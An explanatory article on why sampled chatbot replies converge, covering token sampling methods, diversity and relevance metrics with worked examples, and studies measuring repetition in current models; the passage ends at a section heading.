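# Low diversity in chatbot replies: why sampled responses converge, and what sampling for variety costs in relevance

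## What does it mean for a chatbot's replies to lack diversity?

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which write text by predicting what comes next. This process usually involves chance, so sending the same message twice can produce two different replies. Reply diversity is how much the replies to the same conversation differ from each other. It is low for many open-ended requests, where the replies express the same idea in different words.

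Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, repeatedly gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the prompt "Name a random city in the world" at its default settings. The great majority of the answers were "Valparaíso, Chile", with or without the user's chat history. They offer this as an illustration and give no counts. Each of those replies is correct on its own, since Valparaíso is a city. The lack of diversity is visible only when many replies are compared, so a user who asks once won't notice it.

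### Three kinds of similarity

The Valparaíso answers are similar replies that one model keeps giving to the same prompt. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) call this intra-model repetition in *Artificial Hivemind*, and it is what low reply diversity means.

Repetition within a single model is distinct from inter-model homogeneity, where different models give similar replies. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, two models from the Qwen family both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." A model can also repeat itself without matching any other model. For example, if ten models each had a different default answer when asked to name a city, asking all ten would be a good way to get variety, but it would be useless if they all had the same default.

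A chatbot can also lack diversity by giving the same stock reply in unrelated conversations. Gao, Galley and Li (2018), in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, note that in conversational data many unrelated messages lead to "I don't know." One chatbot can have more variety than another across conversations and still have less among its possible replies to a single message. *ORPO* (2024), a paper on a training method of the same name, compares eight replies per prompt from versions of a small model, Phi-2, trained with ORPO and with a rival method, DPO. The ORPO version's replies were more alike than the DPO version's when the prompt was the same, but less alike across different prompts. The paper suggests that ORPO ties replies more closely to the particular instruction, which would account for both results.

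### The one-to-many property

Repetition is a fault only when there was something else worth saying. In conversation there usually is, because the same conversation can have many good next replies, which researchers call the one-to-many property. *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs* (Lee, Lee and Gan, 2025) gives the example of a couple planning their wedding. One of them has just talked to the airlines and is saying that they are offering discount tickets on a honeymoon package in... when the other interrupts. "The Maldives?" would be a good reply, and so would an excited line about Japan, Fiji, Bali or Hawaii. Lee and colleagues got these five replies by asking five different language models for one each, to keep the replies distinct.

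Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi (2017), in *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, trace the range of valid replies to facts that the conversation leaves out. For example, the right answer to a question may depend on the speaker's hobby, which the text so far doesn't mention. Gao and colleagues use the example "how old are you?", to which "23", "27" and "40" are all valid answers, and all appear in the training data because different people wrote them. Translation, by contrast, is mostly one-to-one in meaning, since the source sentence determines what the output has to convey.

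This property also makes replies hard to grade. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) includes a conversation about a break-in for which the stored model answer is "When was the break-in?" "Was anything stolen?" is also a reasonable reply, but a program that counts overlapping words will give it a low score.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) argues that variation is good or bad only relative to a task. A model asked for the capital of France should give the same answer every time, because any variation would be an error. Some questions call for both consistency and variety. For "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?", the facts about drug interactions should stay fixed, but the range of treatments offered should be wide. Open-ended questions seem to be more common than closed ones, at least among short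 queries. Jiang and colleagues had another model sort 37,426 short English queries that real users had sent to GPT-4, and it classed 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed.

Lexical diversity is difference in wording, and semantic diversity is difference in what the replies say. In an example from Lee and colleagues, "A heavy downpour is happening" and "There's a strong rainfall occurring" share few words but express the same idea. Dhingra distinguishes variety across replies from variety within a single reply. If a model covers five viewpoints in one balanced answer but gives much the same answer on every run, each reply is varied but there is almost no diversity across replies.

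Some similarity is unavoidable. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that replies to the same prompt resemble each other partly because they answer the same prompt. All five honeymoon lines name a holiday destination, as relevant replies should.

### How a model picks its words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the conversation plus whatever it has written so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula, the softmax, turns those scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

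p(reply | conversation) = p(token 1 | conversation) × p(token 2 | conversation, token 1) × ...

Two runs on the same conversation start from the same probabilities and diverge only when they sample different tokens. If the first token of "Valparaíso" has a probability of 0.95, about 19 runs in 20 will start with it, and those runs will vary little after that.

The simplest way to pick tokens is greedy choice, which takes the most probable one at every step. It involves no chance, so every run gives the same reply. Beam search instead keeps a fixed number B of partial replies. At each step, it extends each one by every possible token and keeps the B most probable results. This yields several replies, but *Diverse Beam Search* (2016) describes them as typically minor variations on a single sequence, because most share the same high-scoring beginning.

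Sampling brings in chance by drawing each token at random according to its probability. The main dial is the temperature, T, which divides the scores before the softmax:

p(token) = exp(score / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring options, and near zero the model almost always picks the top one, which amounts to greedy choice. A high temperature spreads probability more evenly. For example, a model might choose among only three cities, Lima, Oslo and Cairo, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Temperature 2 halves the scores to 1, 0.5 and 0, which lowers Lima's probability to 0.51 and raises Cairo's to 0.19.

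| City | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 | T = 1 with top-p 0.9 | T = 1 with min-p 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima | 2 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Oslo | 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Cairo | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 | out | out |

The last two columns show cut-off rules, which discard the less likely tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. Three such rules are common.

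- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, whatever their probabilities. With k = 2, Cairo goes.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, comes from Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. It keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. Lima alone has 0.67, which falls short of 0.9. Lima and Oslo together have 0.91, so the set closes there.
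- Min-p, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, introduced, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.2 the bar stands at 0.2 × 0.67, or about 0.13. Oslo clears it and Cairo doesn't.

Top-p and min-p give the same result here, and also at temperature 2, where both keep all three cities. They differ when one token is far more likely than the rest and the temperature is high. Nguyen and colleagues show this with a sentence that describes a rainbow as the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The token "light" has 98.3% of the probability at temperature 1 but only 34.4% at temperature 3, where the rest is spread across many less likely tokens. Top-p adds tokens in order of probability until their total reaches a threshold, so it still allows "water" and even "a". Min-p sets its threshold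 relative to the probability of "light" and keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

Changing a model's sampling settings may not fix a lack of variety, because Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that acceptable and unacceptable tokens are mixed together in the model's ranking, so no cut-off separates them cleanly. Several recent models also don't let users adjust these settings. The developer documentation for Kimi, a Chinese family of models, lists one whose temperature and top-p are fixed and which returns only one reply per request. According to OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. LiteLLM, a software library that does a similar job, warns users to leave the temperature unset for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI rejects requests that include it.

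### Base models and post-training

The probabilities come from training, which has two main phases. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token on a very large body of text. A base model continues documents, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as a page of exam problems would. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, commonly in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of replies, and training shifts probability towards the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

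All of this shifts probability towards some replies and away from others, and variety tends to shrink in the process. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that base models gave more varied output than fully post-trained ones on average over 15 tasks, although the post-trained models wrote better text. Researchers use the term "mode collapse" when a model ends up with most of its probability on one or a few of the many acceptable replies.

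### Why variety has to fit the conversation

Variety by itself is easy to get. A program that strings random words together will produce a hundred replies with nothing in common, none of them any use. So it makes little sense to measure diversity without also measuring relevance, meaning how well a reply fits the conversation so far. (Lee and colleagues call it contextual coherence.)

Holtzman and colleagues tested both extremes of diversity with GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that is very weak by present standards. They gave it a mock news item about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search soon got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the full distribution avoided repetition, but the text drifted from the unicorns to cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and remarks about lunch and TV reporters.

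Relevance alone is also a poor measure, because a model that answered "Valparaíso" 100 times would get a perfect score. Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore measure both validity, the share of sampled replies that are acceptable answers, and diversity, which they compute only among the acceptable answers. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* similarly counts variety only among outputs that pass a quality threshold. For example, one model might answer the city prompt 100 times with 40 different cities and 60 different strings of nonsense, while a second gives 100 real cities, of which 40 are distinct. Counting every distinct answer gives the first model a score of 100. Counting only distinct valid answers gives both models 40, so only validity distinguishes them, at 0.4 for the first and 1 for the second.

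Banayeeanzade and colleagues also assume that all acceptable answers are equally good, so the ideal model would spread its replies evenly over them. An even spread is what the user asked for when requesting a random city. It suits the honeymoon conversation less well, because some replies are warmer or funnier than others, and the right mix of Bali and Hawaii is hard to say.

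## How are diversity and relevance measured?

The table shows three sets of five possible replies to a user who tells a chatbot, "I failed my driving test today." The replies in the first set express the same condolence in different words, those in the second make five different relevant points, and those in the third are unrelated to the message. Every reply has five words, so length doesn't affect the comparison.

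| One condolence | Five relevant ideas | Five unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| I'm so sorry about that. | What did you fail on? | Penguins live near the sea. |
| Oh no, what bad luck. | You can take it again. | The soup needs more salt. |
| That must be really disappointing. | I failed it twice too. | My printer has run out. |
| What a shame for you. | Did the examiner seem unfair? | Rome was built on hills. |
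| You have my deepest sympathy. | Can I help you practise? | She plays the violin beautifully. |

A measure of semantic diversity should score the first set well below the second, and a measure of relevance should score the third set well below the other two. Several widely used measures fail these tests.

### Counting words

The simplest measures compare wording. They use n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, so "so sorry" is a 2-gram. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, measured diversity with distinct-n:

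distinct-n = number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams

The first set has 22 different words out of 25, so its distinct-1 is 0.88. The second set has five ideas but scores only 0.76, because it reuses common words such as "you" and "it". The unrelated sentences score highest, at 0.92. Distinct-2 is 1 for all three sets, since none of them repeats a 2-gram. Similarly, one technique that Li and colleagues tried made the wording more varied but not the meaning, as with "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue".

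The score was computed over one reply to each of about 2,000 messages, so it measured variety across conversations. To measure reply diversity, researchers compute the score over several replies to the same conversation, then average the results across conversations.

Distinct-n also falls as texts get longer, because common words recur. Psychologists met this problem decades ago when measuring children's speech, as Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, point out. Every extra word a child says adds to the total, but only a new word adds to the count of different ones. Their correction, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), divides the number of different words, N, by the number you would expect in a random text of the same length:

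EAD = N ÷ (V × [1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C])

Here C is the total number of words and V is the vocabulary size, and the formula treats every word as equally likely. Liu and colleagues used a vocabulary of 30,522. For 25 words, the expected number of distinct words is 24.99, so EAD and distinct-1 are practically the same for the driving-test sets. For 30,522 words, it is about 19,300, so the correction is large. EAD is therefore useful for comparing thousands of replies but makes almost no difference for a few short ones.

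To test EAD, Liu and colleagues had crowdworkers rate the diversity of replies from ten dialogue methods. They then computed rank correlations between these ratings and each metric's scores. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On one dataset, the correlation was 0.42 for distinct-1 and 0.62 for EAD; on another, it was 0.62 for distinct-1 and 0.65 for EAD. These figures are rough because ten methods is a small sample. Liu and colleagues also found that EAD still fell with length on Twitter text, although *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as length-independent.

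Self-BLEU, which Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Texygen*, adapts BLEU, a score that compares a text with a reference text. *Towards More Effective Table-to-Text Generation* (2024) sets out how BLEU works. It takes the share of the text's n-grams that also occur in the reference, with a limit on credit for repeated words. It does this for several lengths of n-gram, combines the shares by a geometric mean, and applies a penalty if the text is too short. With n-grams of up to four words, the formula is:

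BLEU = brevity penalty × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

Self-BLEU scores each reply against the other replies as references and averages the results, so a high score means low diversity. All three driving-test sets score 0 once the calculation includes 2-grams, because no two replies share a 2-gram. The score depends heavily on the maximum n-gram length. One model that Zhu and colleagues tested scored 0.966 with n-grams of up to two words and 0.780 with up to five. Adding replies also gives each one more references to match, so a self-BLEU from 10 replies isn't comparable with one from 100.

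Jaccard similarity is the number of words two replies share, divided by the number of different words in the two together. "What did you fail on?" and "You can take it again" share one word out of nine, which gives 0.11. Lee and colleagues average this over all pairs to measure lexical diversity, with lower values meaning more variety. If a model writes fewer than the five replies they asked for, they give each missing pair a similarity of 1, so a model can't improve its score by writing fewer replies. The average is 0.03 for the condolences and 0.08 for the five ideas, so this measure rates the condolences as more varied even though the five ideas differ more in meaning.

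### Comparing meanings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way. Researchers usually average it over all pairs of replies. Sentence-BERT, a common choice, produces one embedding per sentence, while BERTScore matches the embeddings of individual tokens.

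On the driving-test sets, the condolences would normally score as most alike. The unrelated sentences would score as least alike, because the five relevant replies at least share a topic. Replies that share a topic can also score as similar when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of about 0.7 between replies to one prompt that expressed different ideas, which is why they dispute the use of 0.8 as a sign of convergence.

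Two sets of replies can also have the same average similarity but be spread differently. If nine of ten replies are identical and the tenth has nothing in common with them, 36 of the 45 pairs have a similarity of 1 and nine have a similarity of 0, so the average is 0.8. The average is also 0.8 if all ten replies differ slightly and every pair has a similarity of 0.8.

Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, compare meanings in another way. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. They run an NLI model on every pair of replies in both directions and add up the results:

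NLI diversity = number of contradictions − number of entailments

Five replies give 20 comparisons, so the score runs from −20 to 20. A second version weights each label by the model's confidence in it. With ideal labels, the condolences would score −20 and the other two sets 0. The measure therefore distinguishes five ideas from one, but not relevant ideas from unrelated sentences. Ideas that are different but compatible, such as "You can take it again" and "I failed it twice too", also add nothing to the score, whereas a contradiction, such as "You can take it again" and "You can never take it again", would raise it.

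### Counting ideas

People or a language model can also sort the replies by idea and count the groups. A plain count ignores how common each idea is. Ten replies split 8, 1 and 1 contain three ideas, and so do ten replies split 4, 3 and 3. The effective number takes the shares into account:

effective number = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

where p is the share of replies that express each idea. For shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.1 × 2.303 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.639, and exp(0.639) is about 1.9. The replies are about as varied as if they were split evenly between 1.9 ideas. The 4, 3 and 3 split gives 2.97. On the driving-test sets, the effective numbers are 1, 5 and 5.

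Measured diversity depends on the labelling rules. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 750 metaphors about time by what each compared time to. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23 when they counted every comparison, including those in replies that offered several metaphors. It was 1.86 among the 617 replies that gave only one.

Sorting replies into groups also treats any two ideas as either the same or completely different. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extend the effective number to allow degrees of similarity. Their method first puts the similarity of every pair of n replies in an n × n matrix, with 1s on the diagonal, and divides the matrix by n. It then computes the matrix's eigenvalues, λ, which are never negative and add up to 1, so they can play the part of the shares:

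Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ × ln λ)

If the similarity is 1 for the same idea and 0 for different ideas, the 8, 1 and 1 split again gives a Vendi score of 1.9. When there are many ideas, the Vendi score reflects changes in their number more clearly than average dissimilarity does. As the number of equally common, unrelated ideas goes from 2 to 4 to 8, the Vendi score doubles each time, while the expected dissimilarity of two random replies rises only from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875.

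However, the Vendi score is accurate only if the similarities used to compute it are. If an embedding model assigns a similarity of 0.7 to every pair among five replies with different ideas, the eigenvalues are one of 0.76 and four of 0.06, which give a Vendi score of 2.4 instead of 5. Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a measure of quality.

### Testing diversity measures against people

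Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested diversity measures on replies whose variety they controlled. In their content test, crowdworkers read a context, such as a Reddit comment, and wrote five replies that differed as much as possible. Each worker then picked one of these replies and rephrased it five times. This produced 100 sets with varied content and 100 with only varied wording for each task. In their temperature test, a model wrote sets of ten replies at temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2, and they checked whether each measure rose with the temperature. Other crowdworkers rated the diversity of the sets from 1 to 5.

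The table gives rank correlations for replies to Reddit comments, including the two NLI scores that Stasaski and Hearst later computed on the same data. Sets in the content test are classed only as high or low diversity, so even a measure that separated them perfectly would reach a correlation of only about 0.87.

| Measure | Content test | Temperature test |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.34 | 0.89 |
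| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| NLI diversity | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| NLI diversity, weighted by confidence | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Human raters | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Distinct-n scores tracked temperature better than human ratings did, but they were poor at detecting differences in content. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes the form of a reply. They tested only GPT-2 and MASS, a model of the same age, so their conclusion may not hold for newer models.

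Sentence-BERT came close to the human raters on this task. The gap was wider for story endings (0.85 for people, 0.77 for Sentence-BERT) and for completions of three-word prompts (0.78 and 0.68). Tevet and Berant also assembled a harder collection on which distinct-n had no correlation with content. On the dialogue sets in that collection, people scored 0.7 and Sentence-BERT 0.6.

The confidence-weighted NLI score ranks highest among the automatic measures in the content test, but its confidence interval overlaps with Sentence-BERT's, so the data don't show that it is better. When Stasaski and Hearst compared the score's parts with the human ratings, the number of entailments alone had a correlation of −0.65, about as strong as the full score's 0.64, while the number of contradictions had a correlation of only 0.46. Most of the measure's value seems to come from detecting replies that repeat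 each other.

The variety to expect in replies depends on the message they answer. *Pragmatically Appropriate Diversity for Dialogue Evaluation* (2023) reports that replies to questions are much more varied than replies to thanks or to the closing of a conversation. NLI diversity showed these differences more clearly than Sentence-BERT did. A fair comparison of two chatbots therefore needs to use the same conversations, or at least the same mix of questions and goodbyes.

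*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of these tests, which covered 21 embedding-based measures. The test datasets were built to differ in only one respect at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how far apart the categories were. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives in all three respects. Graph Entropy, which links the texts into a network and measures its structure, did best overall. Each dataset had 10,000 items, so the ranking may be different for five or ten replies.

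Schaeffer and colleagues argue that nobody has yet validated a measure under current research conditions, with real users' prompts, current embedding models and many replies per prompt. The closest example they cite is a classifier from NoveltyBench, a 2025 test of variety, trained to recognise when two replies are equivalent. Given one equivalent pair and one distinct pair, it would rate the equivalent pair as more likely to be equivalent about 81% of the time.

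### Measuring relevance

The traditional way to grade a reply is to count the words it shares with a reference, usually a reply that a person gave. Good replies that use different words get low scores, as in the break-in conversation, and may score no better than irrelevant sentences. If the reference for the driving-test message is "Oh no, what happened?", the reply "Oh no, what bad luck" shares three of its five words with the reference. The reply "You can take it again" shares none, and neither does the irrelevant sentence "The soup needs more salt".

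Using several references for each message reduces the problem. Li and colleagues had several references for each of their Twitter messages but only one for each line of film dialogue. Their baseline model's BLEU score was 4.31 on Twitter and 1.28 on the films, and they attributed the low film scores mainly to the single references. BERTScore also helps because it matches embeddings, so synonyms count, but a reply with a new idea still differs from the reference in meaning.

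Stasaski and Hearst used NLI diversity and BERTScore to test a method for making replies more varied. The method starts with five sampled replies, discards the one that contributes least to diversity and samples a replacement. It repeats this until more than 10 of the 20 comparisons between replies are contradictions or it reaches a limit of 20 samples. With DialoGPT, an early dialogue model, average NLI diversity on one dataset rose from 4.11 to 10.24, while BERTScore stayed at 0.862. BERTScore stayed between 0.861 and 0.868 for both models they tested, whichever diversity measure they used, so it may be too coarse to detect a loss of relevance, and they call for human checks.

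Other measures compare the reply with the conversation itself and need no reference. The utterance entailment score that Lee and colleagues use runs an NLI model on the reply and each of the m earlier turns, then averages the results:

entailment score = (1 / m) × Σ NLI(reply, earlier turn)

The entailment score lies between 0 and 1. It can be low for a good reply, because good replies usually add something new. For example, "So you failed your driving test today" follows from "I failed my driving test today", but the better reply, "You can take it again", does not. The average entailment score was only 0.32 in o2mDial, a dataset whose replies Lee and colleagues checked by hand for coherence.

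UniEval instead asks a fine-tuned language model a yes-or-no question: "Is this a coherent response given the dialogue history?" A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. The same hand-checked replies averaged 0.89. Both scores ranked three small models in the same order as human raters. For replies sampled one at a time, UniEval gave 0.73, 0.82 and 0.84, while people found 3.95, 4.73 and 4.88 out of every five replies coherent. The models were quite different in size, which made them easy to rank. Coherence is also easy to achieve. Both "I'm so sorry about that" and "Did the examiner seem unfair?" pass, although only the second is specific to a driving test.

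A general-purpose chatbot can judge text on any criterion a researcher can describe. Schaeffer and colleagues cite studies in which chatbot judges gave higher ratings to text that resembled their own output, and in which ratings changed with the wording of the prompt and the choice of judge. This is a particular problem for research on diversity, because a chatbot judge may mark down a good reply for being unusual.

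Human ratings are the most direct evidence, but they depend on the instructions raters get. Li and colleagues asked people to choose between two systems' replies and told them to prefer the one more specific to the conversation. That instruction favours the question about the examiner over the condolence, whereas raters asked about coherence would judge the two equal. Ratings of diversity and quality also affect each other. In pilot studies by Tevet and Berant, people gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor replies. The researchers therefore had raters judge quality first and then told them to ignore it when judging diversity. They also found that people struggle to rate sets of more than ten replies.

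### Combining the two

The table below gives the results for the driving-test sets, assuming ideal labels for the NLI row and a careful human reader for the rows about ideas and coherence.

| Measure | One condolence | Five relevant ideas | Five unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 (higher = more varied) | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Distinct-2 (higher = more varied) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-BLEU with 2-grams (lower = more varied) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
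| Mean Jaccard similarity (lower = more varied) | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| NLI diversity (higher = more varied) | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Effective number of ideas | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Share of words found in "Oh no, what happened?" | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Coherent replies out of five | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Different ideas among the coherent replies | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Only the last row puts the five relevant ideas first and the unrelated sentences last. The measure in that row leaves out unacceptable replies, as do the measures used by Banayeeanzade and colleagues and by Shypula and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. The result depends on the researcher's threshold for "acceptable" and on the judge. If the judge wrongly rejects unusual replies, a varied model will look repetitive.

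The measure a researcher computes after filtering also affects the result. Suppose a method produces 100 replies, of which only two are acceptable, and those two are very different. The method scores very well on average distance between acceptable replies, but a count of acceptable replies gives it 2 out of 100.

A second approach is to plot diversity against relevance. Most sampling methods have a setting, such as temperature, that trades one for the other. Trying many values produces a curve, and the best combinations form a frontier. In 2018, Zhu and colleagues complained that some new models only shifted the balance between quality and diversity. Comparing two methods at one setting each can't reveal this.

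For example, suppose ordinary sampling gives 95% acceptable replies and 2 distinct ideas at a low temperature, and 80% acceptable replies and 3 ideas at a high one. A new prompt that gives 90% and 3.2 ideas is better than the high temperature on both measures. Compared with the low temperature, it gains variety but loses some relevance. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many ideas ordinary sampling produces at the intermediate temperature where 90% of its replies are acceptable.

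A third approach is to set a minimum validity and choose the most varied method that meets it. In the same example, a minimum of 85% excludes the high temperature, so the new prompt is chosen. Another method that gave 78% acceptable replies and 4 ideas would be chosen if the minimum were 75%, but excluded at 85%. The right minimum depends on the use. A brainstorming tool can have a lower minimum than a helpline because its users expect to discard most of the suggestions.

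## How alike are the replies of present-day chatbots?

When a chatbot answers the same open-ended message many times, its replies usually score as very similar in meaning. Two research groups found this in largely different sets of models. The groups disagree about what the scores show, because any two answers to the same question have something in common. Comparisons with people and web pages help interpret the scores, and in nearly all of them the chatbots are less varied.

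### Fifty replies to each query

Jiang and colleagues took 100 queries from Infinity-Chat, their collection of open-ended messages from GPT-4 users. The collection includes "Name one meaning of life", "Write a May the 4th joke" and a request for a tip on managing coworkers. To check that such queries are open-ended, they showed a sample of 100 to 86 people, with three people judging each query. For 89 of the queries, at least two of the three said yes. The raters disagreed about how many reasonable answers the queries had, with 35% of the ratings above 20 and 19% below three.

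More than 70 models then each wrote 50 replies to every query, at temperature 1 and with top-p set to 0.9. Jiang and colleagues embedded the replies and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs from the same model to the same query. For the 25 models they report in detail, this average was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and query, and above 0.9 for 44%.

Replies were only slightly more varied when a query allowed more reasonable answers. Across 42 models, mean similarity was 0.800 for queries that at least one rater thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.837 for the rest. Rewording a query also added little variety. GPT-4.1 wrote four paraphrases of each of 30 queries, and in the same test of 42 models, mean similarity was 0.821 between replies to the same wording and 0.781 between replies to different wordings. Two users who ask for the same thing in their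 own words will probably still get similar replies.

Jiang and colleagues also had people rate the quality of 750 replies, 15 for each of 50 queries, from 1 to 5. They used the ratings to test automatic judges. They didn't compare each model's diversity with the quality of its replies, so their results can't show whether the more varied models gave worse replies.

### What does a similarity of 0.8 mean?

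For comparison, Jiang and colleagues paired replies to different queries, and every pair had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in September 2026 that this comparison is too easy. One of their examples pairs a blurb for a made-up religion with a 100-word answer about what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen. The two differ in both topic and format. Almost any two sensible answers to the same question would be more alike than these, including two written by people.

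A fairer comparison uses pairs of replies that answer the same query with different ideas, such as one that calls time a river and another that calls it a thief. Jiang and colleagues shared the replies of 43 of their models, and Schaeffer and colleagues looked for such pairs in two ways. First, they had the language model Claude Fable 5 read 100 replies to each of 15 queries and label each reply's main idea. Second, they used a program to group the replies to each of 50 queries by their embeddings, and treated replies from different groups as expressing different ideas.

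| Pairs of replies | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different queries | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same query, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same query, different ideas (embedding groups) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same query, same model, any ideas | – | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from Jiang and colleagues' run with min-p sampling at temperature 2. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the figures at the default settings are at least as high.

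A similarity above 0.8 is therefore poor evidence that two particular replies repeat each other, since between a fifth and a third of pairs with different ideas also reach it. But pairs from the same model reach it two to three times as often, and that gap needs explaining. Some rough arithmetic shows how much repetition it implies. Suppose that 20% of different-idea pairs from a single model exceed 0.8, as in the labelled set, and that every same-idea pair does. If x is the share of pairs with the same idea, then:

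x + 0.20 × (1 − x) = 0.612

This gives x = 0.52, or 0.43 with the 32% figure. In reality, some pairs that express the same idea will fall below 0.8, which would raise x. On these assumptions, two replies from the same model express the same idea at least 40% of the time.

The assumption most open to doubt is that the 20% or 32% also applies to replies from a single model. Those figures come from a pool of 43 models, while the 61% is for pairs from the same model, which also share that model's habits of length and phrasing. Schaeffer and colleagues found that shared style adds almost nothing to similarity when the queries differ, with scores of 0.111 within a model and 0.109 across models. They say style might add something when the topic is the same, and that only a set of human replies could settle this.

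A single threshold also works badly for some queries. In the labelled set, the usual similarity between replies with different ideas ranged from 0.33 for one query to 0.81 for another. A score of 0.8 would be a sign of heavy repetition for the first query but normal for the second. Even within a query, cosine similarity is only a modest guide to whether two replies share an idea. Given one same-idea pair and one different-idea pair, the same-idea pair scores higher about 73% of the time.

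### Rivers and weavers

The best-known example in the *Artificial Hivemind* paper is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reduced the embeddings of 1,250 replies from 25 models to two dimensions and plotted them. The plot showed two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer and colleagues' two-dimensional chart of the 43 models' replies to this request kept only 18% of the variation in the embedding, so ideas that are far apart in the full embedding can land on top of each other. They then ran three clustering methods that use many more dimensions, which found 42, 5 and 4 clusters. With coarser settings, the last two methods can find just two. Because the count depends so much on the method, it is weak evidence of how many ideas there are.

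The labels are more useful. Claude Fable 5 labeled each reply by its metaphors for time, for the 43 models and for a mostly newer set of 15. The percentages can add up to more than 100 because some replies contain several metaphors.

| Time is compared to | 43 models | 15 mostly newer models | Same 15 models, single-metaphor replies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A river | 90.2% | 80.5% | 85.1% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 4.5% | 16.4% | 5.2% |
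| A weaver or tapestry | 3.3% | 13.6% | 3.9% |

One metaphor dominates the replies, and many others, such as candles, glaciers and calligraphers, each appear only rarely. The two-cluster description is therefore wrong, and the models look more repetitive than it suggested.

Schaeffer and colleagues think the tail matters because it shows that the models can already produce alternatives, which a different prompt might bring out. But most of the tail comes from replies that listed several metaphors instead of giving one. Five of the 15 models wrote such lists, which made up 132 of the 750 replies, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in them. A user of one of those five models might get a river, a sculptor and a fire in one reply, and much the same list the next time.

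Replies about time are also unusually repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues asked the 15 models for metaphors about 11 other topics and had the main ideas labelled in 100 sampled replies per topic. The most common idea accounted for 68% of replies about time and 72% about change, but only 24% about food and 23% about nature. Leaving out ideas with fewer than ten replies, the effective number of ideas was 1.6 for time and 4.9 for nature. Anyone who judged chatbots by the river example would overestimate how repetitive they are on most of the other topics.

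Jiang and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits, writing that their river-and-weaver analysis "may oversimplify the multidimensional nature of creative expression" and that embedding similarity may miss some kinds of creative variation.

### Do different models give similar replies?

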